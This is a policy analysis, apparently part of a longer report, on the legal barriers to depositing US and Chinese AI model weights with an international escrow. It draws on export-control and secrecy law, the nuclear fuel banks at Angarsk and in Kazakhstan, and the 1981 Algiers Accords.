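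Once the catalogue is final, a developer with a restricted model would apply for a licence through the commerce authorities, which consult the science authorities. The regulations on technology exports allow 30 working days for the first decision and another 15 to examine the signed contract, so an application could take about nine weeks. The ministry promises automatic licences for some exports, including open-source releases and joint research using foreign resources, but has announced nothing similar for escrow.

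ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints a promise by China's Ministry of Commerce to treat members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, more favourably when they need exports for technology sharing and joint rule-making. This is the closest opening for deposit abroad, since an escrow treaty could arguably count as joint rule-making, but the United States is unlikely to join a Chinese-led organisation. China should instead put escrow on its list of automatic licences.

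An automatic licence would not let a developer deposit a model trained on core data, because companies can't get licences for banned technologies. If the final catalogue keeps that ban, China would have to add an exception to it before the developer could deposit such a model.

### Classified material in the United States

Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets the main US rules for classified information. An official with classification authority can classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and its disclosure must be likely to cause identifiable damage. A model that a company built with its own money doesn't become classified merely because it is dangerous.

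The weights of a version trained on classified documents could be classified too, because the order extends classification to material that restates classified information or generates it "in new form". A developer should therefore keep any version made for the military or the intelligence agencies out of a commercial deposit.

No frontier model, American or Chinese, is publicly known to be classified. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov models for customers in classified environments, but running a model on a classified network doesn't classify the commercial version. A government might conceal that it had classified a model, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that none has been classified.

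An agency can give classified information to a foreign government if a statute, the president or the originating agency allows it. The order counts an "international organization of governments" as a foreign government for this purpose. A depository created by treaty could therefore receive a classified model, but a private foundation would not qualify under that provision.

Approval would still be hard to get. The agency must ensure that the information is protected as well as it would be inside the executive branch. It would struggle to show this for a vault that had Chinese staff or existed to let Chinese inspectors examine the contents. For classified military information, US policy also requires a clearly defined benefit to the United States. The president could order a release, but a later president could refuse later ones.

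Under *Executive Order 13526* (GovInfo, 2010), information does not automatically lose its classification when someone discloses it without permission. Even if a classified model leaked online, the developer would still need approval to send a copy to the depository.

### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has separate rules for "Restricted Data", which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. A private model that could produce a workable bomb design that is still secret might therefore contain Restricted Data without any government involvement, although it is unsettled how the Act applies to an ability spread across a model's weights.

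The Atomic Energy Act normally allows the government to share weapons data only under formal agreements with another nation or a regional defence organisation to which the United States belongs. A depository founded with China fits neither description. The executive order also leaves the Act's requirements in place, so presidential approval under the order would not be enough.

Section 121 of the Atomic Energy Act suspends any provision of the Act that conflicts with a treaty or congressionally approved agreement made after August 1954, for as long as the conflict lasts. A depository treaty could use this section, but it would have to mention Restricted Data explicitly, because a court is unlikely to infer permission to send weapons data to China. It would be easier to test models in the United States for nuclear knowledge and refuse deposits that fail.

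### The ban on sending chemical samples abroad

Congress can forbid deposit abroad even if the president favours it, and it has similarly restricted sending chemical samples abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets OPCW inspectors take samples at chemical plants. They analyse the samples on site where possible and can otherwise send them to OPCW-approved laboratories.

The US Senate accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 on condition that samples collected in the United States stay in the country. Congress put the condition into section 304 of the implementing Act in October 1998. Under that section, no sample that inspectors collect in the United States may be "transferred for analysis to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". The section has no waiver provision, so neither the president nor the company that owns the sample can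 consent to an exception.

The purpose was to protect trade secrets and national security. Residue from a reactor can reveal what a plant makes and how, and a foreign laboratory might pass that on to a competitor. Under other parts of the statute, reproduced in BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), a company that can make an initial case that inspectors leaked its secrets can sue the US government for compensation, and the government must then disprove the claim. Sanctions last at least ten years for foreigners responsible for a leak and at least five for governments that knowingly helped.

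Companies can't use the clause to avoid sampling. Under the State Department rule, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, US authorities first request a voluntary sample but can then require one. In its replies to industry comments, available on vLex, the department warned that withholding a required sample might violate the Act.

Arms-control specialists, including Amy Smithson and Jonathan Tucker, criticised the restriction for weakening verification. If inspectors suspect the US government of cheating, laboratories under its jurisdiction have to help prove it. Other states can demand the same privilege, and a country with something to hide would benefit most. The restriction is hard to reconcile with the convention, which gives inspectors the right to send samples off site and allows no reservations to its main articles.

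Defenders of the condition can reply that the United States has OPCW-approved laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests, and that inspectors can bring their own instruments and supervise the sample from collection to result. Most inspections are routine visits to commercial plants, where inspectors are unlikely to find a weapon but could expose trade secrets. The condition also helped win votes in the Senate, which approved the convention 74 to 26, only seven votes more than the required two-thirds.

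The defence works well for routine inspections but is much weaker when the US government is accused, which is when other states most need an independent answer. The procedure for such accusations is a challenge inspection. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the restriction had not been tested in such a case.

Congress would have stronger reasons to keep model weights at home than chemical samples, because a sample gives a competitor only clues about a product, while a readable copy of the weights is the product. If Congress passed a similar ban on sending weights abroad, the US developer could not use a vault in Geneva, and China would be unlikely to deposit its own model there if the US did not. Both sides would then have to keep their deposits at home under seal, as Iran did with its camera records.

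### Whether encryption changes the status of a secret

The US export rules for unclassified technology treat some encrypted transfers as if no export had happened. The secrecy laws are less generous.

| Law | Status of an encrypted file | What the developer still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State Secrets Law | Still a state secret | Approval to take the drive abroad |
| Data Security Law | Probably still data, since the law covers any electronic record | An assessment, if the file contains important data |
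| Chinese technology catalogue | Unclear, since the announced exclusions don't mention encrypted storage | A written ruling or a licence |
| Executive Order 13526 | Still classified | Approval for foreign custody |
| Atomic Energy Act | Still Restricted Data | An authorised agreement or a treaty |

US agencies can send classified information over ordinary networks if they encrypt it with approved equipment, but only to authorised recipients. The executive order on classified information defines unauthorised disclosure to include a "physical transfer" to an unauthorised recipient, so giving such a recipient an encrypted drive could qualify even if nobody ever opened it.

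The governments also have a practical reason to be strict, since a foreign custodian could copy the encrypted file and wait for someone to break the encryption. US classification often lasts 25 years, and few cryptographers would promise that today's encryption will stay secure that long.

China's Cryptography Law requires special state-controlled cryptography for state secrets, and treats that cryptography as a state secret too. A Chinese agency therefore could not simply encrypt a classified model with commercial software and send it to Geneva. If it used the state-controlled kind, it might have to export that secret cryptography along with the model.

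### Approval, legislation or a fingerprint

The quickest remedy is for each government to approve deposits one at a time. The US president can authorise the release of most classified information, and the Chinese commerce ministry will be able to license restricted models. But the president can't waive a statute like the ban on foreign analysis of samples, and the ministry can't license technology while it is banned. Either government could also easily withhold approval later. For example, if China had already deposited its model, the United States could gain an advantage by delaying its own approval.

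Implementing laws would be more durable. In the United States, a statute could authorise the deposits, the keys and the releases, and compensate developers for leaks. The provision on chemical trade secrets is a good template, although the damages for a leaked frontier model could reach billions of dollars. In China, a treaty that conflicted with existing laws would need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which could change those laws at the same time.

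Legislation is slow, and legislators may add their own conditions. Congress took 18 months after the Senate's vote to implement the chemical treaty, and it wrote the ban on foreign laboratories into the same statute. A later Congress can also override a treaty in US law. The depository treaty should take effect only after both countries have passed their laws, and it should require each side to leave existing deposits in place if its law changes.

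The parties could avoid most of these obstacles by depositing only a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file. The common SHA-256 method reduces the 2-terabyte model to 32 bytes. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash would take about 2^256 attempts. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash, so depositing it shouldn't count as an export of the weights. If the model is classified, the developer should ask the classifying authority before depositing the hash.

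Hashes also let inspectors check random parts of the model without receiving all of it. The developer could divide the file into two million blocks of one megabyte, hash each block, and combine the hashes in pairs until one remained. The depository would hold only that last hash. To prove that a block belonged to the original, the developer would show the block and 21 other hashes, totaling 672 bytes.

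But a hash is useful only while the developer still has the file and agrees to produce it. The depository could detect a substituted file but could not replace a model the developer had deleted. A developer could also hash the wrong model, so inspectors would have to compare the file with the model in use on the day of deposit.

Another option is to keep the encrypted reference copy at home and deposit its sealed key abroad. A key alone fits China's technology catalogue less naturally than the weights do. However, the American rules on access information could still apply, and both governments normally treat keys to classified material as secret. This arrangement therefore suits commercial models better than classified ones. The home state could still destroy the encrypted file.

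The two governments could start by depositing hashes of their models' weights while they negotiate the legislation for full deposits. If Congress or the Standing Committee then refused to let the weights leave the country, each side would still have a dated hash of the other's model that neither government could alter.

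## Nuclear fuel reserves: export licences promised in advance

Even if the United States and China both approved a deposit, either could still refuse an export licence when it was time to release it. Countries that import reactor fuel face a similar risk, because a supplier can cut them off over a political dispute. Two reserves of low-enriched uranium, from which most reactor fuel is made, exist to help such countries. Russia owns the reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, and promised in 2010 to license exports from it whenever the IAEA called for fuel. The IAEA owns the reserve in Kazakhstan, whose government has exempted the fuel from export restrictions.

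### Who can ask for fuel

A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The states that backed the reserves hoped that a guaranteed supply would give other countries less reason to build such plants. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) contains the text of the Angarsk agreement and two studies of the reserves.

To get fuel from Angarsk, a country must belong to the IAEA and have lost its supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. If it has no nuclear weapons, it must have opened all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. The IAEA must also have concluded that the country has not diverted any declared nuclear material, and the IAEA's Board of Governors must not be considering any inspection problem there.

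The IAEA's Director General then orders the release without asking the Board or Russia. Anton Khlopkov, in a study in Yudin's volume, considers this a key part of the mechanism because the Board may include the states that cut off the supply. A depository's treaty could likewise list the conditions for a release and let the director check whether they are met, without a vote. The American and Chinese governments might not trust one official with that power, but they could grant it for routine inspections on dates agreed in advance.

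### Two ways of holding the fuel

The host agreement with Kazakhstan dates from August 2015 and took effect on 31 January 2017. Its text appears in the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017) and in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016). It differs from the Angarsk agreement on almost every point that matters for a depository.

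| | Angarsk | Kazakhstan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner in storage | Russia | The IAEA |
| Safety and security law | Russian, at or above IAEA levels | Kazakh, amended if necessary to meet IAEA standards |
| Immunity in storage | None in the agreement | The IAEA's usual immunities, with more exceptions for entry |
| Storage costs | Russia pays | Kazakhstan pays and charges the IAEA one euro a year |
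| Liability for nuclear damage | Set by the Vienna Convention of 1963, or falls on the owner if the convention doesn't apply | Falls on the plant operator under the amended convention |
| Export | Russia promises the licences | Exempt from restrictions, on 90 days' notice |
| Disputes | Consultations | Arbitration |
| Ending the agreement | Either side, on one year's notice | At the end of a ten-year term, by consent, or on one year's notice after a serious breach |

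Angarsk resembles an arrangement in which a developer keeps its model in its own country and its government promises to release the model on request. The Kazakh bank is closer to a true depository because an international body holds the material in a third state.

### From Angarsk to the port

Russia set aside 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the chemical form that enrichment plants use. That is enough to fill a large reactor twice, and the IAEA valued it at about $250 million in 2010. Russia finished filling the reserve that November (World Nuclear News, *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*, 2010).

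Before it can receive fuel, a country must sign an agreement with the IAEA. It promises not to use the fuel for weapons and not to enrich it further or re-export it without the agency's consent. The Director General then notifies Russia, which takes the fuel more than 5,000 kilometres by rail to St Petersburg. Ownership passes to the IAEA at the port, and the agency can immediately transfer it to the customer. The agency pays the market price on the day of delivery.

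The IAEA insisted on taking ownership at the port to limit its liability for accidents. Until then the fuel is Russian property on Russian soil, without the agency's immunity, so the rail journey depends on Russian cooperation. A depository would face the same tradeoff with a developer's drives. If it took legal possession when the drives left the developer's office, its immunity could protect them in transit, but it would also be liable for any that were lost.

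### Russia's promise to issue the licences

Once the Director General has sent the notification, Article I.11 of the Angarsk agreement obliges Russia to "make all necessary arrangements for issuing timeously all authorizations and licenses" that Russian law requires for the export. A parallel paragraph covers permits to bring in the transport containers and to move the fuel across Russia. Because a missing container permit could stop a shipment just as a missing export licence could, a depository's treaty should cover permits for storage devices and inspectors' computers as well as for the model.

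Without an advance promise, a government that receives an export application during a crisis knows who wants the material and what it could gain by withholding it. It can refuse, add conditions or leave the application unanswered, usually without breaking any obligation. In 2010, before any customer existed, Russia promised to license the exports. If the Director General calls for fuel, a refusal or a long delay would breach the agreement, even if Russia has since quarrelled with the customer.

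However, Russia has only promised to issue licences, and the IAEA doesn't hold any yet. The word "timeously" sets no deadline. The licences must also comply with Russian legislation, which Russia can change, and no clause fixes the applicable law as it stood in 2010. If Russia did change the law, the IAEA would have a good argument that Russia must still deliver the fuel, because Article I.2 separately obliges it to deliver the fuel to St Petersburg, and a state generally can't use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty.

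In the example deposit, each government could promise to license a release within five working days of the depository certifying that the treaty's conditions were met. If a government had not replied by then, the release would count as approved. The American promise would also have to cover any licence requirement that the Commerce Department later imposed by letter.

Before the reserve opened, Russia removed the Angarsk complex from a list of highly restricted sites, authorised the company that stores the fuel to own nuclear material, and changed customs rules so that inspectors could bring in equipment. The company also completed a pilot sale in December 2008 to test its arrangements with customs, the port and insurers. A depository could run a similar test by exporting an obsolete model under the full licensing procedure. This would reveal missing permits while nobody had much reason to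 exploit the gaps.

A government can also promise export licences without setting aside any fuel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes a British proposal for an "enrichment bond", under which supplier states would legally bind themselves in advance to allow exports and the IAEA would act as guarantor. This would cost less than a reserve, but inspectors would have no stock to check, whereas at Angarsk they can confirm that the promised fuel exists.

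### The IAEA's fuel in a Kazakh plant

The Kazakh reserve is stored in an 880-square-metre warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. The plant owns and manages the building, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. France's Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the fuel in 60 steel cylinders in late 2019.

Donors contributed about $150 million, enough for the first ten years, NS Energy reported. The donors were NTI, the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan. The IAEA buys the fuel and pays to transport it, while Kazakhstan pays for storage, including electricity and staff. The agreement sets the rent at one euro a year, whereas the treaty on Estonia's data embassy doesn't set a price.

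Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security, but the agreement requires Kazakhstan to apply IAEA standards as the agency revises them and to amend its laws if necessary. Similar wording would suit a depository, whose encryption and physical security would have to improve over the decades.

The fuel and the bank are inviolable, and entry requires the Director General's consent except in three cases. Kazakh regulators can enter for safety and security inspections, the plant's staff can enter to do their contractual work, and officials can enter when there is an actual or imminent emergency. The plant must record every such entry and report it to the IAEA. The first exception makes sense for uranium hexafluoride, which produces a highly toxic gas if it leaks into moist air. Encrypted drives don't pose this danger, so a depository should not accept routine inspections by the host.

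Some of the other clauses would suit a depository almost unchanged:

- If the plant closes or can't do its work, Kazakhstan must see that its duties are still performed.
- Kazakhstan must tell the IAEA promptly about any change in its laws or in the plant's licence that could affect the fuel.
- If Kazakhstan accuses the agency of abusing an immunity and consultations fail, arbitrators decide. Even if Kazakhstan wins, it can't withdraw an immunity in a way that obstructs the agency's main work.

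The last clause is safer than the Swiss Host State Act, which lets the host government decide for itself whether an abuse has occurred.

The liability clauses would be harder to copy. Kazakhstan compensates the IAEA for claims caused by Kazakh officials or by the plant, and the limits of its insurance don't cap what it owes. (Separate rules apply to nuclear damage.) A host would probably refuse unlimited liability for a leaked AI model, since nobody can estimate what the leak might cost.

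The IAEA can export its fuel free of Kazakh prohibitions and restrictions, but it must give Kazakhstan notice. It must list what it will move at least 90 days ahead, and name the means of transport and the points of entry or exit at least 30 days ahead. That wait is acceptable for reactors, which typically refuel every one to two years, but too long for an inspection due within ten days. A depository could avoid the delay by giving notice of all its planned exports when it accepts the deposit.

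### Crossing the neighbours' territory

Kazakhstan is landlocked, and its promise to let the fuel leave doesn't bind the states around it. The IAEA therefore signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, two months before the host agreement, and another with China in 2017. Under the Russian agreement, summarised in FAOLEX's *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Russia must ensure safe transit, and its state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, is responsible for implementation. IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano said at the signing that the agreement covered fuel and equipment travelling to and from the bank.

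In September 2018 the agency also hired the Russian company Tenex to handle the logistics of moving the cylinders in Russia, World Nuclear News reported. The treaty gave the IAEA a right to cross Russia, but the agency had no trains or port services reserved until it had that contract.

Switzerland, Austria and Luxembourg are landlocked too. A depository there could avoid customs in transit countries by sending drives on direct flights, but the planes would still need permission to fly over other states. In July 2013 the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna after several European governments reportedly denied it passage, apparently because they suspected Edward Snowden was on board. A depository's founders should ask the neighbouring states for overflight and transit rights before they choose a host.

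### If the host breaks its promise

The IAEA would have little legal recourse if Russia refused to release the Angarsk fuel. The agreement provides only for consultations. The agency can't sue Russia at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties there, and an advisory opinion from the court would not be binding. The customer isn't a party to the agreement with Russia. The IAEA would not yet have paid, so it would lose no money, but the customer might have to shut down a reactor.

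Russia can also end the agreement for any reason on one year's notice. It would still have to honour a request during that year, but a government that expected a dispute could give notice early. A depository's treaty should keep the promised licences in force for existing deposits even after the treaty ends.

The IAEA has a much stronger position in Kazakhstan because it already owns the fuel and can take the government to arbitration. If Kazakhstan commits a serious breach, the agency can end the agreement on a year's notice, and Kazakhstan must pay to move the bank abroad if the breach makes that necessary. These remedies are slow. If Kazakhstan failed to name its arbitrator, the agency would have to wait six months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The two arbitrators could then take another six months to agree on a third. A country that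 needed the fuel for its next refuelling might not be able to wait that long.

A depository would need a faster remedy. The founding treaty could let an emergency arbitrator, chosen in advance by both governments, order a release within days. If one government disobeyed, the other could withhold its own model from inspection until the first complied. The threat would give both governments a reason to keep their promises, though carrying it out would suspend the inspections the treaty was meant to guarantee.

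### Unused so far, and the war in Ukraine

No country is publicly known to have drawn on either reserve. The Kazakh bank held 90 tonnes when IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi visited in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). The reserves may have reassured importers without releasing any fuel, but Russia's promise to issue export licences for the Angarsk reserve remains untested.

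The war in Ukraine has made access to the fuel less certain, though it is not known to have blocked access, since nobody seems to have asked for fuel. Fuel from Angarsk has to leave through St Petersburg, and sanctions could make it harder to find a ship, insure the cargo or pay a Russian company on the day of delivery. Fuel from Kazakhstan can travel through China instead. Kazatomprom also sends some of its commercial uranium across the Caspian Sea, but the IAEA would need the consent of Azerbaijan and Georgia, or of other states along the way, to use that route.

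Russia has used export controls on enriched uranium in a political dispute. In November 2024 it restricted exports to the United States, which had banned imports of Russian enriched uranium earlier that year. The restriction didn't concern the Angarsk reserve, but a country that supported Ukraine would have reason to doubt that the licensing office would treat an IAEA request on its behalf any differently.

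The Angarsk agreement has no exception for war. If Ukraine had met the conditions and the IAEA had requested fuel on its behalf, Russia would have been obliged to supply a country it was invading. Ukraine turned to the American company Westinghouse instead. An escrow treaty that suspended releases in wartime would not rely on the United States or China to keep a promise to an enemy.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

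Russia loses little by keeping its promise, because it sells ordinary reactor fuel at the market price, usually to a country that poses no threat to it. An American licence for the example deposit would let Chinese inspectors examine a valuable American model. The United States would gain little from that inspection, so it would be more tempted than Russia to break its promise. Holding the two inspections at the same time would reduce the temptation, since a government that refused would lose its chance to inspect the other's model.

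Enriched uranium is also interchangeable, so if Russia withheld its fuel, the Kazakh bank could supply material of the same standard. If inspectors need to see a particular model, only a second copy of the same weights could replace it, and a copy kept in another country would need its own promises on export and transit.

The greatest difference between uranium and model weights is that nobody can copy uranium. If a thief takes a cylinder, inspectors can find the loss by counting, and the IAEA regains control of the material if the police recover the cylinder with its contents. Copying unencrypted weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors could find every drive present and every seal intact after a theft. Nobody could recall the leaked copy or know how many others existed.

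The fuel reserves are therefore a poor precedent for the release itself. After a release at Angarsk, the customer owns the fuel and takes it home. In an escrow, the promised licences should allow inspectors to test the model on the depository's computers and leave with their results, but not with a readable copy of the weights.

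## The 1981 Algiers Accords: assets held in third states

In January 1981, Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen Iran's assets. The two governments barely spoke to each other, and Algeria mediated the Algiers Accords between them. Under the accords, the Bank of England held much of an escrow worth almost $8 billion until the hostages had left Iran. The escrow released money that month, which the fuel reserves have yet to do with their fuel.

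### An exchange through Algeria and Britain

Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. Ten days later, after news that Iran planned to withdraw its money from American banks, President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets. The freeze also covered dollar deposits at American banks' foreign branches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Neither side wanted to go first in an exchange, since the other might then keep both the money and the hostages.

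An American negotiator met an Iranian official in Bonn in September 1980, with West Germany as go-between. But Algeria issued the main text of the final agreement, the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). The declaration, dated 19 January, set out each side's commitments.

The Bank of England held the assets in accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank, which acted as escrow agent. Once the Algerian government certified that the hostages had safely left Iran, the Algerian central bank would tell the Bank of England to release the assets. The British bankers therefore never had to judge whether Iran had kept its promise. A depository could separate these jobs too, with a panel to certify that the conditions for a release exist and a custodian to check only that the certificate is genuine. (The panel would have to be safe from pressure,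 because the instruction that cost Czechoslovakia its gold in 1939 was genuine too.)

Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, the money would go back to the United States, but if the United States withdrew, Iran could still collect by getting the hostages out within the 72 hours. A similar rule would suit model escrow, because a party about to comply could still get its inspection if the other side withdrew at the last minute.

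### Where the money went

American officials began moving assets before the agreement was final. Time reported that they relabelled some 4,000 gold bars in New York as the Bank of England's property. The same amount of British gold in London was relabelled as United States property, ready for Iran, so nobody had to ship any.

An executive order then "licensed, authorized, directed, and compelled" the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer Iran's assets to the Bank of England, according to the Office of the Federal Register. A licence alone would have lifted the freeze, but the compulsion also gave the bank a defence if a creditor sued it for releasing the assets. A home state could use the same wording in an order to a developer, which might otherwise have to justify to its shareholders handing over its most valuable property.

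American banks paid over the Iranian deposits from their foreign branches, and the Federal Reserve supplied the gold and securities it held itself. The total was $7.955 billion. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986) describes how the Bank of England divided it after the hostages left on 20 January:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | $3.667 billion | To repay loans to Iran from groups of banks that included an American one |
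| A second account at the Bank of England | $1.418 billion | To pay Iran's other debts to American banks and settle disputes over interest |
| Iran's central bank | About $2.87 billion | For Iran to use freely |

Iran thus received only 36% of the money at once. The main escrow lasted only hours, but the second account stayed open in London for years. Under a settlement recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), the two governments agreed to move that account's remaining balance to the Netherlands.

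The $3.667 billion was more than the loans required. In March 1986 the Federal Reserve still held $485 million, including interest, and no clause covered the surplus. The United States argued that only new negotiations could settle the matter. The tribunal disagreed, because the United States had promised to restore Iran's financial position as far as possible. In 1987 the US government agreed to return about $454 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*.

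Iran waited six years for that money because the drafters had not planned for a surplus and the money had ended up with the other party's central bank. Model escrow could also produce leftovers, such as the working copy on a test computer or the key shares that holders have already used. The agreement should set out who deletes them, when, and how the other party can verify the deletion.

### The creditors' claims

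Many American companies had claims on the frozen assets, including banks that had lent Iran money and contractors it had not paid. Soon after the freeze, the Treasury licensed them to sue Iran and attach its property, but not to obtain final judgments. They eventually filed about 400 suits. If the courts had let them collect, the government would have had less to offer for the hostages.

The Treasury's rules already made any attachment void without a licence and allowed it to revoke licences at any time. In the autumn of 1980, Justice Department lawyers advised that the president could cancel the attachments by revoking the licences. The government also asked the courts to pause the lawsuits. A federal court in California paused 20 cases, but one in New York refused to pause 96.

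On 19 January 1981 Carter signed ten executive orders to carry out the agreement. They revoked the licences, nullified any interest in the assets that anyone other than Iran had acquired since the freeze, and ordered banks to transfer the assets to the Federal Reserve. On 24 February his successor, Ronald Reagan, suspended the claimants' lawsuits and left them to take their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. If the tribunal found it had no jurisdiction over a claim, the American lawsuit could resume.

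The banks did much better than the contractors. Almost two-thirds of the escrow, $5.085 billion, was set aside for bank claims, while a contractor lost its attachment and had to start its claim again in The Hague.

### Dames & Moore v Regan

Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, said Iran's atomic energy organisation owed it $3,436,694.30 plus interest for site studies it had carried out for a planned nuclear power plant in Iran. It attached the property of several Iranian banks in December 1979 and won its case in early 1981, but the new orders kept it from collecting. In April it sued the US government and the Treasury secretary, Donald Regan.

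The January escrow had ended by then. The dispute concerned Iranian deposits in banks inside the United States, which the government had promised to transfer by 19 July. A district court dismissed the firm's suit but, pending an appeal, barred the government from moving property the firm had attached. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court ruled, heard it on 24 June and decided for the government on 2 July.

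The justices treated the attachments and the lawsuits separately. For the attachments, they relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its transfer during a declared emergency. The firm had also obtained its attachments under licences that it knew the government could revoke. The court said that frozen assets serve as a "bargaining chip", and that giving priority to private creditors' attachments could destroy the assets' value in negotiations.

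Suspending the lawsuits was harder to justify. The court found that IEEPA did not authorise the president to do this, because a claim for money is not itself a transaction in Iranian property. It still upheld the suspension, because presidents had long settled citizens' claims against foreign states and Congress had accepted the practice. It also gave weight to the claimants' access to the tribunal. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and did not give the president unlimited power to settle claims.

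The court held that the firm was not entitled to compensation for its attachments because a revocable attachment wasn't the kind of property the Constitution protects. Justice Lewis Powell did not join that part of the opinion. The court left open whether the government might owe compensation for suspending the lawsuits.

A ruling for the firm could have taken away the government's power to move the attached deposits, though it could not have undone the hostage exchange. The government had told the court that Iran could treat the United States as in breach after 19 July. The deposits were also meant to fund the account that would pay the tribunal's awards. Half of each transfer would go into the account until it held $1 billion, so the United States had to transfer $2 billion to fill it. Creditors with attachments might have taken much of that money, leaving other creditors with awards that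 Iran had little reason to pay.

### Protection in London and the Netherlands

Britain does not appear to have published a treaty or passed a special law to protect the January escrow. Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament two days after the exchange that the detailed terms were confidential (Hansard, 1981), so they may have included a government assurance.

The State Immunity Act 1978, a general statute, already gave the accounts considerable protection. Under the Act, creditors normally cannot enforce judgments against a foreign central bank's property in Britain unless the bank consents in writing. The accounts were in the name of Algeria's central bank. Even if a judge had disregarded the name, much of the money would probably have counted as the property of Iran's central bank, which the Act also protected.

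The account for tribunal awards, the Security Account, was at the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, a subsidiary managed by the Dutch central bank. The Dutch protected it by treaty, through diplomatic notes exchanged with the United States, Algeria and Iran in July and August 1981. The American notes are in Tractatenblad's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1981), and the Iranian notes are in a later Tractatenblad with the same title.

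Both treaties make the money immune from attachment, including any that the Settlement Bank deposits elsewhere. Iran's version also expressly bars the enforcement of court judgments against the money. The Settlement Bank and the Dutch central bank have immunity from lawsuits about the account, and they can go to court to assert it without waiving it. (When Argentina's creditors attached deposits in Basel, the Bank for International Settlements had no such clause and replied only by letter.)

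Like a headquarters agreement, the Dutch treaties bind only their parties. If the Settlement Bank had placed some of the money with a bank in Frankfurt, a creditor could have asked a German court to attach it.

The two governments also had to protect the custodian from losses. The terms considered in *Iran-United States (Case A/1)* (1985) split the bank's fees equally between the governments and made them jointly and severally liable to indemnify it, so the bank could recover a whole loss from either one. The United States and China could give a depository the same guarantee. A custodian facing a ruinous lawsuit would then have less reason to settle by giving up a deposit.

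### Iran stops topping up the account

The Security Account had to stay open until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it. If the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up. Iran did so for about a decade, then stopped in November 1992.

The United States asked the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal to order Iran to restore the balance. According to the tribunal, the United States also asked for permission to pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance was back at $500 million. The tribunal's decision did not end the dispute, and in September 2003, almost eleven years after Iran had stopped paying, the tribunal held a hearing in a second case about the account.

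The exchange in January 1981 worked because each side still held something the other wanted. Once Iran had recovered its free assets, the United States had less leverage and had to rely on litigation. Model escrow would have the same weakness if developers had to deposit each new version of their models, because a developer could make the first deposit on time and delay the next. The American and Chinese updates should therefore be due on the same day, like the inspections.

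The Dutch protection has nevertheless lasted. *Exchange of Notes between the Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1981), an entry in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, lists no termination date for the agreement with Iran.

### Clearing claims on a model

In 1981 the United States had to change its own rules before it could deliver the assets, because a promise to Iran would not by itself have released a bank from an American court order. A developer's weights could be subject to private claims too. A lender might have taken them as security for a loan, or a rival might have obtained an injunction against moving them. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors could ask the court to sell the model.

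The president probably couldn't clear these claims as Carter did. IEEPA covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and an American company's weights don't ordinarily qualify. The government could argue that the treaty gave China an interest in the deposited copy, but I wouldn't want an inspection to depend on that argument. Before the weights leave the country, Congress should pass a statute that gives the escrow priority over liens and injunctions and lets claimants seek money but not the return of the deposit. China would need an equivalent law for its own developer's creditors.

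Existing claims would need more care than later ones. Dames & Moore had no right to compensation for its attachments because they had been revocable from the start. A lender that took a lien on a model before Congress acted would have a stronger claim that the government had taken its property. The compensation might still be small because the lender, unlike Iran's creditors, would have a second copy of the asset to pursue and could enforce its lien against the weights the developer kept.

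Some claimants would object to the deposited copy itself. A company that proved a developer had trained a model on its trade secrets might ask a court to have every copy destroyed. If the court agreed, the developer would be ordered to destroy a file that the treaty required it to preserve. The statute could exempt the deposited copy as long as it was used only for inspections. The company would probably accept this more readily if it could also claim compensation.

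### Why the custodians were central banks

The Bank of England already had vaults, accounts and experienced staff, so it could act within days. It was also harder for the US government to command than an American bank's London branch, which Carter's freeze had covered. The Dutch account took much longer to set up. The Declaration allowed 30 days to arrange a custodian, but the parties did not sign the final technical agreements until 17 August, almost seven months after the Declaration.

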